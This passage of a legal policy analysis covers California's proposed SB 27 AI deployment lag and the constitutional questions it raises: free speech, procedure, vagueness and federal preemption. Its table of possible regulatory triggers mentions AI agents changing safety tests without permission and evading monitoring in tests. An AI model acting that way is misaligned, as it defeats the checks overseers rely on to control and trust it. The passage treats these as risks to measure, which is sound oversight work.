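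A power to cap something is weaker than a ban because the state might never use it. But Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI praising the report and describing it as including a ban.

Mowshowitz notes that AB 1 and SB 27 implement the report's recommendations and in some places go further. The deployment lag appears to go further. It would restrict new models that only help human engineers, which is well short of designing a successor alone, and it would start on a fixed date regardless of what the state had found by then.

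### What the state would have to find under SB 27

SB 27's lag and compute cap would take effect without any finding by OES, so the legislature itself has to be convinced they are necessary. From July 2027, OES could use its additional powers, but only after finding that the pace of AI might threaten security or developers' control of their systems, and considering less burdensome options.

A finding that the pace *might* threaten control is much easier to make than a finding that it does. Suppose that in August 2027, a company's reports show its models improving much faster than before, and outside testers find that its agents can avoid monitoring. If OES wanted to stop the company from automating research, it would first have to ask whether a longer lag, or more computing power for safety, would deal with the problem.

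A duty to consider milder options is weaker than a duty to choose the mildest one that works. OES could consider a longer lag, explain why it would be inadequate, and still impose the stronger order. California courts generally uphold an agency's regulations unless they are arbitrary or unsupported by evidence, so OES would need a good written record rather than proof.

The law could make findings more predictable by naming the measurements OES should use. The thresholds in this table are illustrations and don't come from the bill.

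| Measurement | Possible trigger | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which models improve | Twice the rate before AI contributed much to research | Larger training runs or new training methods may be the cause |
| Length of research tasks AI can complete alone | Tasks that take a skilled researcher a month | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Speedup reported by employees | A median of five times | People often misjudge their own speed |
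| Research decisions that no person reviews | Half of all decisions to start a large experiment | A company can add reviewers who approve everything |
| Serious loss of control over agents | One case of agents changing safety tests without permission | Companies with better monitoring discover more cases |
| Tests of monitoring | Outside testers avoid detection in 10% of attempts | The result depends on the testers' skill |

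SB 27's monthly reports would supply only some of these measurements, so inspectors or outside evaluators would probably have to collect the rest.

The law should also specify how certain OES must be before it acts. METR estimated the speedup in Anthropic's progress at 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the trigger were a twofold speedup, OES could act now under a law that required only a realistic possibility that the speedup had reached two. It could not act yet if the central estimate had to reach two. If the whole interval had to be above two, OES would have to wait until the central estimate reached about 2.5, assuming the uncertainty stayed proportionally the same. Requiring proof that AI caused the speedup would make the wait longer.

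### Does freedom of speech cover AI research?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A trial court and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated the program's source code, the form people can read, as speech. The panel's decision isn't binding because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew it in order to rehear the case. Two other federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment protects code as expression, but that governments have more freedom to regulate what code does. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

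Mark and Scher predict that courts would protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a language model as a protected extension of that person's speech, without giving the model rights of its own.

How closely a court examines a law depends on how the law affects speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. If a law regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a restriction that goes no further than necessary to serve it. Ordinary business regulation needs only a rational basis.

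The evidence lawmakers need depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies. In 2011, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed correlation rather than causation. In January 2025, it upheld the federal law against TikTok under intermediate scrutiny, accepting Congress's prediction that China could misuse Americans' data without requiring proof that it had. The current evidence about automated AI research could plausibly satisfy intermediate scrutiny but would probably fail strict scrutiny. Courts might also defer less to California than they did to Congress, which was acting on national security.

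### A rule about tools compared with a ban on research

Mark and Scher's main examples are a licensing system for AI models and a system for classifying AI research as secret. A deployment lag is neither, so their conclusions apply to it only indirectly.

California's best argument is that the lag doesn't forbid anyone from pursuing or publishing an idea. An engineer could invent a training method, test it using an older model and describe it in a paper. The lag would control only when a company could use a particular model for certain kinds of work. Governments have long restricted how researchers work, for example in experiments on people. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments for several months while a citizens' committee studied the risks, and then allowed them under safety rules.

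A developer could reply that SB 27 treats identical requests differently depending on their subject. It lets an engineer ask a new model to improve a bank's program but not the program that trains the next frontier model. It also restricts what the company may do with the information it gets back. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records for marketing while allowing others to use the same records. In 1983, it struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. A developer could compare its model to the ink and point out that SB 27, too, would apply to only a few companies.

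Both of those laws burdened communication with people outside the company, whereas the lag mainly affects how a company makes a product. Courts would therefore most likely apply intermediate scrutiny or something milder, though none has ruled on a rule of this kind. The restriction on using a model's output is probably the hardest part to defend. The legislature could make it easier to defend by limiting it to code and data that go into a frontier training run, since it would then look more like a rule about a product's ingredients.

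Secrecy rules for research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as a classic prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it is published. Under settled law, courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a trial judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

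The government could defend a ban on certain experiments, such as a moratorium on developing self-improving AI, more easily than a secrecy rule, because the ban would regulate conduct rather than publication. But the ban would be harder to defend than a lag, because it would leave researchers no lawful way to do the work, while a lag lets them continue with older tools.

### Could companies refuse to report?

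SB 27's monthly reporting requirement may face a stronger free-speech challenge than the lag, because it forces companies to speak. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. But figures about chips and models are less controversial, and courts usually allow governments to require plain factual disclosures about products.

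The Ninth Circuit may soon clarify the rules for AI companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A trial court refused to suspend the law during the case. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal. The state argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest", a phrase from the intermediate scrutiny test. If courts struck down SB 27's reporting requirements, OES would lose much of the evidence it needs for its findings, even if they upheld the lag.

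### Who may impose the restriction, and how quickly?

A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of vast economic or political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that federal restrictions on AI development would require a new statute, and they worry that normal rulemaking would be too slow.

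A reader of the AI Futures Project's August proposal reached a similar conclusion about emergency powers. The reader cited *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, but the decision is still a warning against using old statutes for new purposes. The reader estimated that a new federal rule would take four to six years, including 12 to 24 months of rulemaking after Congress acted. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

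Even if Congress acted that quickly, an agency would still need time to write the rules. Setting the length of the lag in the statute avoids most of this delay, which gives SB 27's automatic restrictions an advantage over powers that depend on a finding.

The major questions doctrine doesn't limit the powers that California gives its own agencies, but California's courts require the legislature to make the fundamental policy choices and give an agency enough guidance to carry them out. If the legislature specifies the lag and the cap and defines the findings clearly, OES's powers should be fairly secure. They would be more vulnerable if OES could decide for itself how much AI progress was too much.

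OES could have difficulty making its planned quarterly adjustments under California's usual procedure. The public normally has 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and a state office then has 30 working days, or about six weeks, to review it. Those two steps take nearly the whole quarter, not counting the time OES needs to draft the regulation and answer comments. The legislature would probably need to provide a faster procedure, with a prompt hearing for companies that object.

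### Vague terms and fair procedures

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses and imposes only civil penalties, because companies can hire lawyers and ask the regulator for guidance. They demand more precision when a law carries prison time or restricts speech.

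Lifland and colleagues worry that SB 27's lag may be too vague to enforce. Such vagueness would also be a legal risk. It would help if the law listed examples of what "materially" improves training. The federal proposals that threaten employees with prison would need clearer definitions than SB 27 does.

Mark and Scher expect few problems from the rest of the constitutional guarantee of due process, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Suppose a company finishes a model on 10 March 2028 under a 90-day lag. If the law entitles the company to use the model for research from 8 June, an order on 7 June delaying only that company would probably require notice and a hearing. If OES lengthened the lag for every covered developer through a general regulation, the Constitution would not normally require a separate hearing for each company,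 a distinction the Supreme Court settled in 1915.

### Could federal law override California's?

Congress can override state laws on AI, but the president can't do so by executive order alone. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from two House members. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would prohibit states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A deployment lag fits that description closely, so SB 27 would probably be unenforceable during those years even if it had already taken effect. Newsom has instead asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America.

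Without a federal statute, companies could argue that California was interfering with commerce between states. The Constitution clearly prevents a state from favouring its own businesses, but SB 27 would apply the same rule to every covered developer, wherever it was based. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set standards for pork from other states and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it affects business elsewhere.

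That law applied to meat sold in California, but SB 27 could affect an engineer in Seattle who uses a model in a Texas data centre to write code that never reaches California. The state would have a stronger case if it required companies to obey the lag in order to sell AI models to Californians, although no court has decided whether it may attach such a condition to research done elsewhere.
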